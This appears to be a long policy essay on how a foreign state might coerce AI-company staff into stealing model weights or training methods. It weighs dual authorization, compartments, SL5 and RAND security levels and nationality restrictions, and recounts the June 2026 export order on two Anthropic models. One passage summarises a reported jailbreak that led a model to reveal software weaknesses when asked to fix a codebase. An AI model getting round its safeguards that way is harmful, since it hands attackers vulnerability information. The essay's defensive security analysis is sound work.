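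Some neutral measures depend more than others on whether insiders are willing. Confidential reporting and help for relatives are useful to someone who wants to resist, but not to someone like Abouammo, who wanted the watch. If most insiders are willing, companies should expect less from support programmes and rely more on access limits and monitoring. Support could prevent thefts that monitoring would miss if many insiders are unwilling.

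Better evidence would have to include approaches that failed. AI companies could record every suspicious approach that employees report, including what the person wanted, whether they made a threat, and whether the employee had citizenship, relatives or property in the state concerned. Companies could then pool these records with names removed. The records would omit approaches that employees didn't report, but they would at least show whether X mostly contacts people like Tomas or people like Mira.

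## Whether access controls hold when one state can pressure several employees

Dual authorization, the rule that two people must approve a sensitive action such as moving the model weights, works even when the company has no reason to suspect either person. But it fails if the same pressure makes both approvers give in, which could happen if both have parents in X and the police there visit both families.

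### Why a second approver may add little

Suppose a state has a 1 percent chance of coercing each of two approvers in a given year, and coercing one doesn't change its chance of coercing the other. The chance that it coerces both that year is 1 percent of 1 percent, or one in 10,000.

If X has a 20 percent chance of coercing the second approver once it has coerced the first, the chance that it coerces both rises to 0.2 percent, or one year in 500. That is twenty times higher than in the first case, even though X's chance with each person, considered alone, can still be 1 percent. Adding the second approver now makes the theft only five times less likely, instead of 100 times.

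These figures are invented, but the two risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because officials who have learned to frighten one family can use the same methods on another. The first employee can also tell X which colleagues approve transfers, who is in debt and who has a sick father back home.

Two approvers who have nothing in common can still face correlated risks, because both risks depend on whether X tries to steal the weights. Suppose X tries in one year out of ten, and in that year has a 10 percent chance of coercing each approver. Each person's average risk is 1 percent a year. But the chance that X coerces both in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, which is ten times what it would be if the risks were independent. This correlation exists even if neither approver has a relative in X, so no rule about relatives or passports would remove it.

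A real company also needs more than two approvers, because people sleep and go on leave. Suppose it has 50 weight custodians, any two of whom can approve a transfer together, and X has an independent 1 percent chance of coercing each in a given year. Because 50 people form 1,225 possible pairs, the chance that X coerces at least two of them that year is about 9 percent. With only two custodians, it would be 0.01 percent.

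### Choosing who approves

The company can weaken these links by changing how it picks approvers. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 Standard builds on the US government's standard security controls, which advise organisations to consider rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion.

Choosing the second approver at random lowers the risk further. Suppose X has coerced two of the 50 custodians, and one of them asks to move the weights. If software draws the second approver from the other 49, it picks the accomplice one time in 49, or about 2 percent of the time. Otherwise the request goes to a colleague who can refuse and report it. This lowers the yearly risk in the example from about 9 percent to about 0.2 percent, provided that only one coerced custodian makes a request, and only once. The company therefore has to investigate cancelled and repeated requests. It also has to draw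 from people who understand what they are approving, since a tired colleague from another team may approve a request without checking it.

A third approver helps much less if X can reach all three. In the two-person example, if X has a 20 percent chance of coercing the third person after coercing the first two, the risk falls from 0.2 percent to 0.04 percent. If the third person instead has an independent 1 percent risk, the risk falls to 0.002 percent. A third approver also causes delay. In its guidance, the government already warns organisations to consider how dual authorization would affect emergencies that need an immediate response.

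The company could instead bar people exposed to the same state from approving anything together. Mira, the US citizen with parents in X, could approve a transfer with Dale but not with Lena, who owns an apartment in X. If this made the two risks independent, the chance that X coerces both approvers would return to 0.01 percent. It would probably stay somewhat higher, because X could still target both. If ten of the 50 custodians had strong ties to X, the rule would forbid only 45 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or about 4 percent.

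A company could base this pairing rule on nationality by never letting two nationals of X approve the same action. This would not exclude anyone from the job, but it would still get some pairs wrong. Mira and Lena could approve an action together because Mira is American, despite her ties to X. Tomas and Lena could not, although X has little leverage over Tomas. Basing the rule on people's ties to X would fix both mistakes if everyone disclosed those ties.

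Excluding X's nationals altogether would prevent the same pairs as the nationality version, but Tomas and Lena would both lose the job. Two naturalised Americans with parents in X could still approve a theft together.

| Remedy | Effect in the invented examples | Excludes anyone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude nationals of X | 0.2% falls to 0.01% if both approvers were nationals; no change if both are naturalised Americans | Yes | Misses Mira |
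| Third approver | 0.2% falls to 0.04%, or to 0.002% if the third person's risk is independent | No | Slows urgent work |
| Separate people exposed to the same state | 0.2% falls towards 0.01% | No | Depends on people disclosing their ties |
| Random draw | Two coerced custodians in a pool of 50 meet one time in 49 | No | Fails if approvers don't check requests |

The first figure for excluding nationals is based on the assumption that each replacement carries an independent 1 percent risk. A company could also combine the remedies. For example, when Mira makes a request, the software could draw only from custodians without ties to X.

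Published security frameworks include parts of these remedies. At the third of their five levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend threshold cryptography, which splits a secret key among several people or components and requires a minimum number of them to combine their shares. A company could set that minimum at three. At the fourth level, they add rotating duties and compulsory holidays, which give someone else a chance to notice misuse.

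Both frameworks already apply the idea behind pairing by exposure to equipment. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on the links between secure sites, so that one compromised supplier can't expose the traffic. At RAND's top level, equipment for the most sensitive compartments comes from different vendors for the same reason. Neither framework applies this reasoning to the two people in its instructions for two-person approval, though doing so would require no new technology.

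Dual authorization also forces X to approach a second employee, who might report it. But if X arrests the father of the first employee who reports, the second may hear about it from her own parents and be too afraid to report.

### Secrets that need only one person

A state may need to pressure two custodians to move the model weights, but it can learn a training method by pressuring just one person who knows it.

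The RAND framework for algorithmic insights is the most detailed attempt to address this problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts, interviewed eight, and searched the literature. They describe 44 ways to steal an insight and five levels of protection, each of which adds to the one below. A company also has to secure its models to an appropriate standard, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

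Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research. Most worked in security, and three specialised in attacks that work through people. The framework is therefore probably a better guide to what would stop a spy than to how much the protections would slow research.

Its compartments become stricter with each level. At the second level, staff informally limit sensitive research to the teams that need it. At the third, the company documents each compartment, gives it a codeword and requires members to sign a separate confidentiality agreement. The top two levels would change researchers' personal lives as well as their work.

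| | Fourth level | Fifth level |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No internet connection for the most sensitive production systems, no Wi-Fi in secure facilities, and soundproof rooms for the most sensitive discussions | Staff in the top compartments work in only one, and moving to another needs a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period |
| Vetting | Staff disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion, and a security team compares their building entries, travel, meetings and communications | Staff hold a clearance from a single country or pass an equivalent check |
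| Travel | Staff need approval in advance, especially for high-risk destinations | Senior managers approve risky trips and may forbid some of them entirely |
| Communication | The company reviews papers and social media posts, and staff may not discuss insights on personal devices, even in encrypted apps | Staff discuss insights only in approved places |

Some of these rules address coercion directly. A travel rule could keep Tomas from flying to X, where officials could detain him, but it wouldn't help Mira's parents, who already live there.

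### Fewer people or fewer nationalities

These rules can't stop a person from talking, so the number of people who know an insight matters a great deal. Their nationality might matter too, if it predicts who will be coerced.

Suppose 200 employees know a valuable training method, and 40 of them are nationals of state X. Each year, X has a 0.2 percent chance of coercing each of the other 160. The table gives the chance that X gets the method from at least one employee in a year, depending on whether its own nationals are ten times or only twice as likely to be coerced as the others.

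| Who knows the method | Nationals ten times as easy to coerce | Nationals twice as easy to coerce |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 68% | 38% |
| The 160 who are not nationals of X | 27% | 27% |
| 20 people, including four nationals of X | 11% | 5% |
| 20 people, none of them nationals of X | 4% | 4% |

Telling fewer people the method lowers the risk more than excluding X's nationals does. No nationality rule could get the risk below 27 percent while 160 people knew the method. Once the group is small, also excluding X's nationals would lower the risk by about another seven percentage points in the first case and by less than one in the second.

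But limiting the method to the small group excludes 180 people, while the nationality rule excludes only 40. Per person excluded, the nationality rule reduces the risk more in both columns. A company that can't work with such a small group therefore has a reason to consider nationality, at least if it has good evidence that nationals of X are easier to coerce.

Whether a company could restrict an insight to 20 people depends on the insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that engineers and support staff often need to know a technique to apply it, and that some insights stay valuable for years and others for only weeks. Keeping a method within a small group only until rivals catch up would be less of a burden than keeping it secret permanently.

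In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, was sceptical of both strict compartments and all-American staffing. She said that compartments like those in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also said that the companies had no time to switch to an all-American staff, that an extremely high proportion of their technical staff were not US citizens, and that US clearances took too long. She wanted new checks that would admit anyone who could pass them and wanted to be on "Team USA". Her description of the workforce relied on informal impressions from working with the companies, so it is weak evidence of exact proportions, but she had good reason to know what their security teams found practical.

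A nationality rule also protects only what a company discovers after adopting it. The nationals it excludes still know the earlier methods, and X can approach them after they leave. A nationality-neutral rule under which the company shares fewer new discoveries has the same limit, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to resign because of their nationality.

### What companies have built so far

AI companies have started to separate people physically. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has put parts of its offices behind "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

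These barriers reduce the number of people who overhear a conversation or see a whiteboard, but they don't stop someone who is allowed in the room. They can also fail to keep out someone who isn't allowed in. In the Alfozan case, the OpenAI engineer allegedly got back into a conference room days after staff had found a recorder there.

Companies are also hiring counterintelligence specialists. OpenAI hired 22 between January and mid-November 2026, up from nine in all of 2025, and Nvidia hired 16, according to workforce data reported by Ma. Most of these jobs at AI firms pay between $200,000 and $500,000. A former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk-management firm said demand for experienced people exceeded supply. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own employees, and it told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting,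 access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what developers should tell regulators, notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. Those statements are better evidence of whether a coerced employee could still steal the weights than hiring figures, which show only how much attention companies are paying to the problem.

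In its 2026 share filing, Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors could put pressure on its staff. Companies list such risks whether or not they have happened, so the warning isn't evidence of an actual case. *The China Clause*, a newsletter's summary (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), reports that Anthropic also told investors in the filing that its export-control measures had not always been effective and that it had voluntarily disclosed violations. Anthropic added that people of some nationalities may need government authorisation to see certain technology or source code, even inside the United States. It may therefore have to apply some nationality rules whether or not it thinks they protect against coercion.

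Full protection is still years away. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were between the second and third of RAND's five security levels for protecting model weights, though a few might have begun work on the fourth. Her team is building prototypes of data centres at the fifth level (SL5) in coordination with AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile from the AI safety research programme MATS.

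Some of the remaining problems are legal. The SL5 project's *Open Questions* raises the question of whether the privacy and background-check laws of states such as California and Illinois would let companies carry out all the monitoring it proposes, even if they had the software ready.

### Restrictions until the controls are ready

Present controls fall short of SL5, but neutral measures may eventually suffice. As a compromise, a company could limit access for X's nationals during the years before controls that apply to everyone are strong enough, then remove the limit.

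The compromise is most persuasive for weight custodians because there are so few of them. Tomas would also lose less from two or three years without one kind of access than from a permanent ban.

Excluding state X's nationals may reduce risk least when controls are weakest. Suppose X has a 25 percent chance each year of stealing a model's weights by hacking and an independent 2 percent chance of getting them by coercing its own nationals. The total risk is 26.5 percent, and excluding those nationals lowers it to 25 percent. Even that small reduction could disappear if X responds by putting more effort into hacking.

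Now suppose the company secures its network, cutting the hacking risk to 1 percent, but leaves its rules for insiders unchanged. The total risk is about 3 percent, and excluding X's nationals lowers it to 1 percent. If random draws and better access rules then reduce the coercion risk to 0.2 percent, the total is about 1.2 percent and exclusion removes only 0.2 percentage points. In this example, securing the network is more urgent while the company is still easy to hack, and a temporary nationality rule is most useful after the company has stopped most hackers but before it has good controls on insiders.

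The company could also improve its neutral measures within weeks, rather than waiting until 2029, by shortening its list of custodians, drawing approvers at random and separating people exposed to the same state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can probably start on the first three of their five levels now, including insider-risk programmes and formal compartments. Anyone proposing an interim nationality rule should therefore have to show that it would reduce the risk left after these steps.

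A general bar on foreign staff makes much less sense as a stopgap, because replacing much of the research team might take as long as building the controls.

Opponents can reply that temporary rules tend to become permanent. This is plausible because managers will be blamed if they lift the restriction and someone from X later steals the weights, but will rarely have to answer for researchers who go elsewhere because of it. The people under the restriction may also be too few, or too worried about their visas, to object.

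The Commerce Department's June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, but it led Anthropic to suspend two products worldwide, which gave a powerful company a reason to fight it. A rule that kept six engineers away from the model weights would disrupt the company far less and could last much longer. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic has warned investors that similar government restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models.

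"Until the controls are ready" is also a poor end date. In May 2025 the SL5 Task Force hoped to make SL5 possible within three years, and by March 2026 its target was 2028 or 2029. Attackers will improve in the meantime, so a manager could always say the controls weren't ready.

A company that wanted an interim restriction could set it to expire after 12 months. To renew it, a named executive would have to identify the missing control, explain why faster neutral measures could not replace it, and estimate how much risk the restriction removed. Once the restriction expired, Tomas could apply to be a custodian on the same terms as everyone else.

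## What restrictions have done in practice, and their cost in talent

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign persons, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two Anthropic models. The ban lasted 18 days. The government has also limited access to its national laboratories by nationality, and some members of Congress want to go much further. Both restrictions give some idea of the downsides of nationality rules, though neither was a response to the coercion of AI researchers.

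### The order of June 12

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. The two models had similar technical foundations, but Fable had extra safeguards. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, described it as the first export control to target specific AI models.

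Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Accounts differ on which employees the order covered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) refers to foreign nationals, which includes Lena, the hypothetical citizen of X with a green card. Just Security describes the letter as covering foreign persons, a legal category that excludes her. Tomas, who is on a work visa, would have lost access either way.

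The reported trigger was a possible "jailbreak" that researchers at Amazon had found in Fable, and it was unrelated to pressure on staff. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, in this case to extract information about weaknesses in software. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

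The episode can therefore help show what is lost by barring foreign persons, but not whether barring them prevents coercion. The bar was an odd remedy even for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used the same trick as a foreign one.

Most of the objections concerned customers. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. According to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), they wrote that Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, so it was dangerous to take good tools away from defenders without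 a good reason. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, focused on staff, predicting that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to return to China (Fortune, 2026).

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

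None of those commitments concerned the citizenship of Anthropic's employees. If officials had been worried about foreign staff, they would presumably have asked for one that did. The bar seems to have worked mainly as a way to take two products off the market and get the company to negotiate. It did win concessions, since Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release.

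The shutdown is a poor guide to how much harm a bar on employees alone would do. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, but an employer has to know the immigration status of its own staff. A bar on employees wouldn't affect customers, and nearly all of the harm would be to research. That harm was probably small in June, because foreign staff lost access to only two models for about twelve working days, and the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models. A permanent bar would be far more serious, because people who build models need to use the newest ones.

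### The proposal to bar foreign staff

Some officials had already suggested a wider rule during discussions of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in early June. It would have barred foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced AI models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the order, according to Just Security, which cites the technology publication The Information.

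The June 12 letter revived the worry at other companies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the company had made a strong case to the government that building AI requires top talent from all over the world. 董's *“Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports his message, citing The Information. OpenAI's general counsel also warned staff not to coordinate a response with Anthropic or other AI companies, because antitrust rules applied. Companies that share an interest in keeping foreign researchers may therefore have to make their case separately.

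Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said officials were especially concerned about Chinese citizens working on frontier models and about whether AI companies had strong controls. If he is right, a bar on all foreign persons would exclude Canadians and Indians because of a concern about China.

Under the Pentagon's own argument against Anthropic, controls could be an alternative to restrictions on foreign staff. Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic's foreign staff were a security risk, but he also wrote that "technical and security assurances" from the leaders of other AI companies reduced the same risk there, Axios reported. One of those other companies is OpenAI, where roughly half of the research team aren't U.S. persons, by Katrina Mulligan's estimate. On Michael's account, a company can employ many foreign researchers and still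 satisfy the Pentagon. The court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, which is a reason not to give his declaration too much weight, either as evidence that foreign staff are a risk or as evidence that assurances reduce it.

If the June rule had applied to every company, its effects would have depended on how freely the government granted licences. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that it would make frontier models unprofitable, and potentially illegal, to develop because so many foreigners work on them. That goes too far if the government grants licences freely, but the ordinary process for licensing foreign employees is slow. Just Security explains that each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. While they decide, the company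 has to keep the employee away from the controlled work.

Suppose a company has 1,000 foreign persons who need access to its newest model, and officials decide 20 applications a week. The last person would wait almost a year, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

### The national laboratories

The Energy Department oversees 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from nuclear weapons to clean energy and AI. Congress has already barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of the nuclear weapons laboratories, though it allows waivers. The other laboratories do a lot of unclassified science and admit many foreign researchers.

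Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee want a ban that covers all of them. Their *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025) would keep out nationals of the same four countries and Cuba, except for US citizens and permanent residents. If X were on the list, the bill would bar Tomas and admit Lena and Mira.

The ban would start on the day the bill became law and would apply even to people a laboratory had already approved. To make an exception, the energy secretary would have to consult the department's counterintelligence chief and a senior FBI official, certify that the benefits to the country outweighed the risks, and issue a written waiver. Six congressional committees would receive the reasons within 30 days. The bill resembles the narrow rule for weight custodians but would cover whole institutions instead of a few jobs.

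Cotton introduced the bill in March 2025, and in June 2026 its sponsors complained that Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it. In August Representative Pat Harrigan was leading a House version that would cover all 17 laboratories, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

The best recent figures come from the department's data for fiscal year 2025, which the two senators cited in a letter that Senator Mike Lee's office published as *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026).

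| Type of access by Chinese nationals | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| Short-term visits | About 1,900 |
| Long-term research assignments | About 1,300 |
| Formal employment | About 2,100 |
| Use of research facilities, in person or remotely | More than 5,000 times |

These rows can't be added together. The last row counts occasions, so a scientist who logged in to the same instrument 50 times might be counted 50 times, and a visitor who later returned on an assignment might be counted in two rows. The figures also can't be compared with Cotton's earlier count of 8,000 visitors, which included Russians.

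The GATE Act exempts permanent residents, and the letter doesn't say how many of the 2,100 employees have green cards. The laboratories could therefore lose anywhere from a few of these employees to all of them.

Waivers might reduce the loss, but the energy secretary would have to certify each one and give Congress the reasons. The table's visits and assignments total about 3,200 a year. If the people involved in one in ten deserved an exception, the secretary would have to certify about 320 cases a year. Given the secretary's other duties, the number signed would probably be far lower.

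The senators assert in their letter that Chinese nationals are infiltrating the laboratories to steal technology, but they don't identify a theft by any of the people they count. They reasonably ask the department whether any of these people can reach export-controlled technology, and how many. Until the department answers, the figures measure the presence of Chinese nationals, not the loss of technology. Paul Dabbar, the former official who wants a default ban, told the Senate of "a whole generation of successful efforts by Communist China on stealing stuff", the South China Morning Post reported. Even if he is right, a ban would stop only thefts that depend on access by the people it excludes.

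The sponsors also tie the issue to AI, arguing in Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* that Chinese access compromises the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses the national laboratories to help the United States beat China in AI. But the laboratories only partly resemble AI companies. Much of their unclassified research is published in journals, so a spy may gain less from it than from an AI company's unpublished methods. A laboratory that loses a visiting physicist can also often continue its other work, whereas an AI company under a general bar would lose much of the team that builds its main product.

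### Who works on AI in the United States

People in this debate often use several figures about foreign researchers as if they measured the same thing. The first three in the table come from Just Security, which took them from CSET and from MacroPolo, a project that tracks where AI researchers study and work. The fourth is Mulligan's estimate.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
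| Roughly 70 percent, July 2023 | Leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad | How many have since become citizens or permanent residents |
| 38 percent in 2024, up from 29 percent five years earlier | Researchers published at leading AI conferences who took their first degree in China | Their citizenship |
| 72 percent | China-educated AI researchers who now work at US institutions | How long they have been there, and how many left |
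| Roughly half, 2026 | OpenAI's research team who aren't U.S. persons | Which countries they come from |

Only the last figure comes close to the share of people a bar on foreign persons would exclude, and it covers one team at one company. The 70 percent figure is much broader. It includes Mira, an American citizen born in X, and would include an American who earned a degree in Britain.

The Chinese-educated share is a better guide to how much American companies depend on these researchers than to how many a nationality limit would exclude. If more than a third of the people publishing at the top conferences took their first degree in China, an American company that stops recruiting from that group gives up a large part of the field, and the rise from 29 percent means that this loss has been growing. But a limit on Chinese nationals would exclude fewer people than the figure suggests, since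 some of these graduates have become American.

The 72 percent figure shows where people work at one moment, though it is sometimes taken as proof that Chinese researchers stay in the United States. Measuring how many stay would require following the same people for several years after they graduate and counting those who leave. The share at one moment can be high even if many people leave, provided that enough new people arrive. The figure also can't show whether more researchers left in 2025 or 2026 than before, or whether fewer came.

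### Separating security rules from everything else

A researcher who moves from San Francisco to Beijing usually has several reasons. She may have had visa trouble, received a better offer, wanted to live near her parents, or feared investigation because of her background. OpenAI was already expanding its help for staff affected by immigration enforcement, which is unrelated to who can access the model weights.

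China is also recruiting. Just Security mentions Qiming, a state talent programme, and says Beijing has approached leading researchers with no ties to China. Xi Jinping has set a goal of a "competitive advantage" in talent by 2035. Some people would accept these offers even if American companies had no security rules, so critics who attribute every departure to restrictions overstate how much talent the restrictions drive away.

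Comparing two employers would help separate the effect of a restriction from other reasons people leave. Suppose one AI company limits access for nationals of country X and another doesn't. Over the following year, the share of X's nationals who leave rises from 6 to 14 percent at the first company and from 6 to 11 percent at the second. Both groups live under the same visa rules and receive the same kinds of offers from X. The 5-point rise at the second company is then a rough estimate of the effect of everything else, and the additional 3 points at the first are a rough estimate of the effect of the restriction.

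Even this comparison would probably understate the damage. When Anthropic received the June letter, people at OpenAI worried too, although the letter didn't apply to them. If a rule at the first company leads staff at the second to leave, the gap between the two shrinks, and the rule looks less harmful than it was.

The effect on arrivals is even harder to measure. A student abroad who reads about the rule and applies to a company in London instead never appears in American employers' records. Researchers would have to ask students abroad where they had considered applying and why they decided against it.

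The published figures don't allow such a comparison for the June order. Marcus's prediction of a return to China was plausible, but the government lifted the order after 18 days, before it could have had much effect on where people lived. Researchers with leases and children in school usually need longer than that to emigrate.

### How much talent a rule would cost

Supporters of a narrow rule can fairly reply that most of these figures don't apply to their proposal, which wouldn't exclude half of a research team. The hypothetical company from earlier sections has 3,000 employees, including 300 nationals of X and 50 weight custodians. If nationals of X hold custodian jobs in proportion to their numbers, a rule limited to those jobs would affect five people. All five could keep doing research, and perhaps none would leave.

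Just Security makes a similar point in favour of technology control plans, which confine the burden of licensing to a small set of roles. The argument holds only if the set stays small, and a rule covering everyone who uses an unreleased model would include nearly every researcher at an AI company. The June order was that broad, and so was the idea officials had floated beforehand.

Opponents of a general bar also argue that it could help the state it is meant to stop. Suppose the company excludes all 300 nationals of X, and 30 of them move to X as a result. They take their skills and what they remember about how the company trains its models. X can then hire or question them directly instead of pressuring them from a distance by threatening their parents.

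In the earlier example, excluding the 300 prevented about ten cases of coercion over ten years. If 30 people return to X because of the rule, it prevents about one case for every three who return. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the coerced employees would have stolen. A copy of the model weights might well be worth more to X than three experienced researchers, but one conversation about a training method might be worth much less, particularly since methods go out of date and skilled people can keep inventing new ones.

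The argument about returning researchers is therefore strong against a broad rule that mainly protects insights, but weak against a narrow rule that protects weights. Its strength also depends on where the researchers go. If the 30 moved to Toronto or Paris, X would gain little, though the American company would still lose them.

### What controls on everyone cost

Nationality-neutral measures also restrict the talent that companies can use. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a framework that the White House showed to companies in August 2026. During the government's 30-day review of a model before its release, companies would limit employees' access to it, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. As reported, the access limit applies to employees regardless of citizenship.

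For a month, many of the people who built the model would have no access to it, and researchers who wanted it for their own work would have to use an older one. A company can plan for that inconvenience. Permanent compartments of the kind the RAND framework describes would slow research more.

Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued and strict compartments slowed a company's progress by 25 percent, a figure chosen for illustration, then after a year the company would need about 30 percent more computing power to get the same result than it would have needed without them. That would be very expensive for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

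A general bar on foreign persons could easily do more harm. If it removed half of the research team and progress fell by half, the company would need about 68 percent more computing power after a year to make up the difference. The actual slowdown could be smaller, because the remaining researchers would drop the least promising projects first, or larger, if the company lost the only two people who understood an essential system.

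A narrow rule would lose much less talent than either, and one that kept five people away from the weights would barely slow research. But a company worried about insights leaking would need the compartments whether or not it adopted the rule.

Strict controls can also put off recruits of every nationality. Someone with several offers may not want to work where guards search bags, managers must approve foreign holidays and nobody may discuss a result on a personal phone. A company loses the most candidates if it is the only one with such rules, because they can go to a rival. If every leading company had them, a candidate who disliked the rules would have to go to a university, a smaller firm or another country.

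Strong controls may help a company recruit abroad in one way. If officials care most about whether AI companies have such controls, as Mehta and Michael suggest, a company that has them can argue more convincingly against a bar on its foreign staff. A researcher in X deciding whether to move to California might prefer an employer that searches every employee's bag to one that could lose permission to employ her.

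## Fairness, and whether unequal treatment weakens security

A company that kept five people away from the model weights would lose little talent, but those five could still object that the rule was unfair. Tomas, the hypothetical citizen of X on a work visa, has done nothing wrong. If the company refuses to make him a weight custodian, the reason is what X's government might do to him. Opponents of nationality-based restrictions also object on practical grounds that people who feel distrusted stop reporting threats. This objection is independent of the one about fairness, since an unfair rule could still prevent thefts.

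### The person under the restriction

An employee whose father is in jail because of her job is a victim of X's government. A nationality rule makes her employer penalize her too, along with other nationals of X, most of whom have not been threatened. In the hypothetical company from earlier sections, the rule excluded 299 people whom X would have left alone that year, and none of them could reverse the exclusion through good conduct.

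Such a rule can also change how people see colleagues it doesn't cover. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* describes a stereotype of Asian Americans as very competent but cold and untrustworthy, which becomes more harmful when the public sees China as an adversary. Dale, the American with a surname from X, could suffer from that stereotype even though he would pass under every version of the rule.

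Supporters can answer that nobody has a right to hold the model weights, and that turning Tomas down for one job doesn't accuse him of anything. Airlines turn down pilots with poor eyesight, though it isn't the pilots' fault, because a mistake would harm passengers. If X stole a dangerous model, people far outside the company might be harmed too.

That is a good defence of strict selection, but an eye test measures the applicant's own eyes, while citizenship is only a proxy for X's power over Tomas. A closer comparison would be an airline that rejected everyone from families with a history of bad eyesight. We would think that outrageous if the airline could test them, and less so if no test existed. The company has no reliable way to check Tomas's account of his life in X, so the rule is easier to defend now than it would be if investigators found a way to do so.

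### Whether losing access protects the employee

Some supporters argue that restrictions protect the people they exclude, because X has no reason to threaten someone for weights they can't access. This applies to people of any nationality. Mira, the US citizen whose parents live in X, has more to fear than Tomas does, so a company that restricted people for their own protection would restrict her first.

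X also has to know who lacks access. Access lists are normally secret, and an officer in X may assume that anyone at a famous AI company can get hold of its models. A published nationality rule has an advantage here because it lets X learn that none of its nationals is a custodian. Suppose five of the invented company's 300 nationals of X would otherwise have been custodians. The published rule also makes the other 295 a little safer, because X no longer has to wonder which of them to approach. But X can also work out from the rule that it should look at naturalised Americans.

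The protection covers little beyond the weights. Tomas would still know how the company trains its models and who the custodians are. He could also leave a recorder in a meeting room, as prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan did at OpenAI. The company would have to take away most of his job to make him worthless to X.

An employer that mainly wanted to protect its staff could let them choose whether to have custodian access. Anyone could decline it privately, without giving a reason or losing pay, and Mira might be relieved to do so. If she wanted the access, the company could still refuse, but it would then be protecting the weights rather than her, and should tell her so.

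### When everyone is under the same rules

Neutral measures such as bag searches and work monitoring burden far more people, nearly all of them innocent, but each loses less than Tomas would. The managers who write the rules also have to live under them, which gives them a reason to drop the pointless ones. They have no such reason when a rule applies only to nationals of X.

A rule worded the same for everyone can still burden some people much more than others. If foreign travel needs approval, Dale barely notices because he takes his holidays in Oregon, but Mira has to ask permission to see her father when he falls ill. If staff must report every foreign contact, Mira files 52 reports a year for her weekly calls to her parents, while Dale files none.

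Some of this difference is justified, because X can threaten her parents. But reporting the same routine phone call for the fifty-second time adds nothing to security. Mira could report the relationship once, then report only changes and anything suspicious. The company could decide on emergency family travel within a day, and pay for her parents to meet her in a third country when a trip to X is too dangerous.

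A company could also dishonestly choose a neutral-sounding rule because it expects X's nationals to leave as a result. This would be at least as unfair as an open restriction, and harder for them to challenge.

### The China Initiative

The main American precedent is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched on November 1, 2018, to counter national security threats from China, according to Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022). Attorney General Jeff Sessions said the threats extended beyond defence and intelligence to universities and research institutions.

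Prosecutors brought 77 cases under the China Initiative, according to an *MIT Technology Review* count cited in *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists came under open investigation and about two dozen faced criminal charges. It says the Initiative mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin over "research integrity", above all for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions on grant applications.

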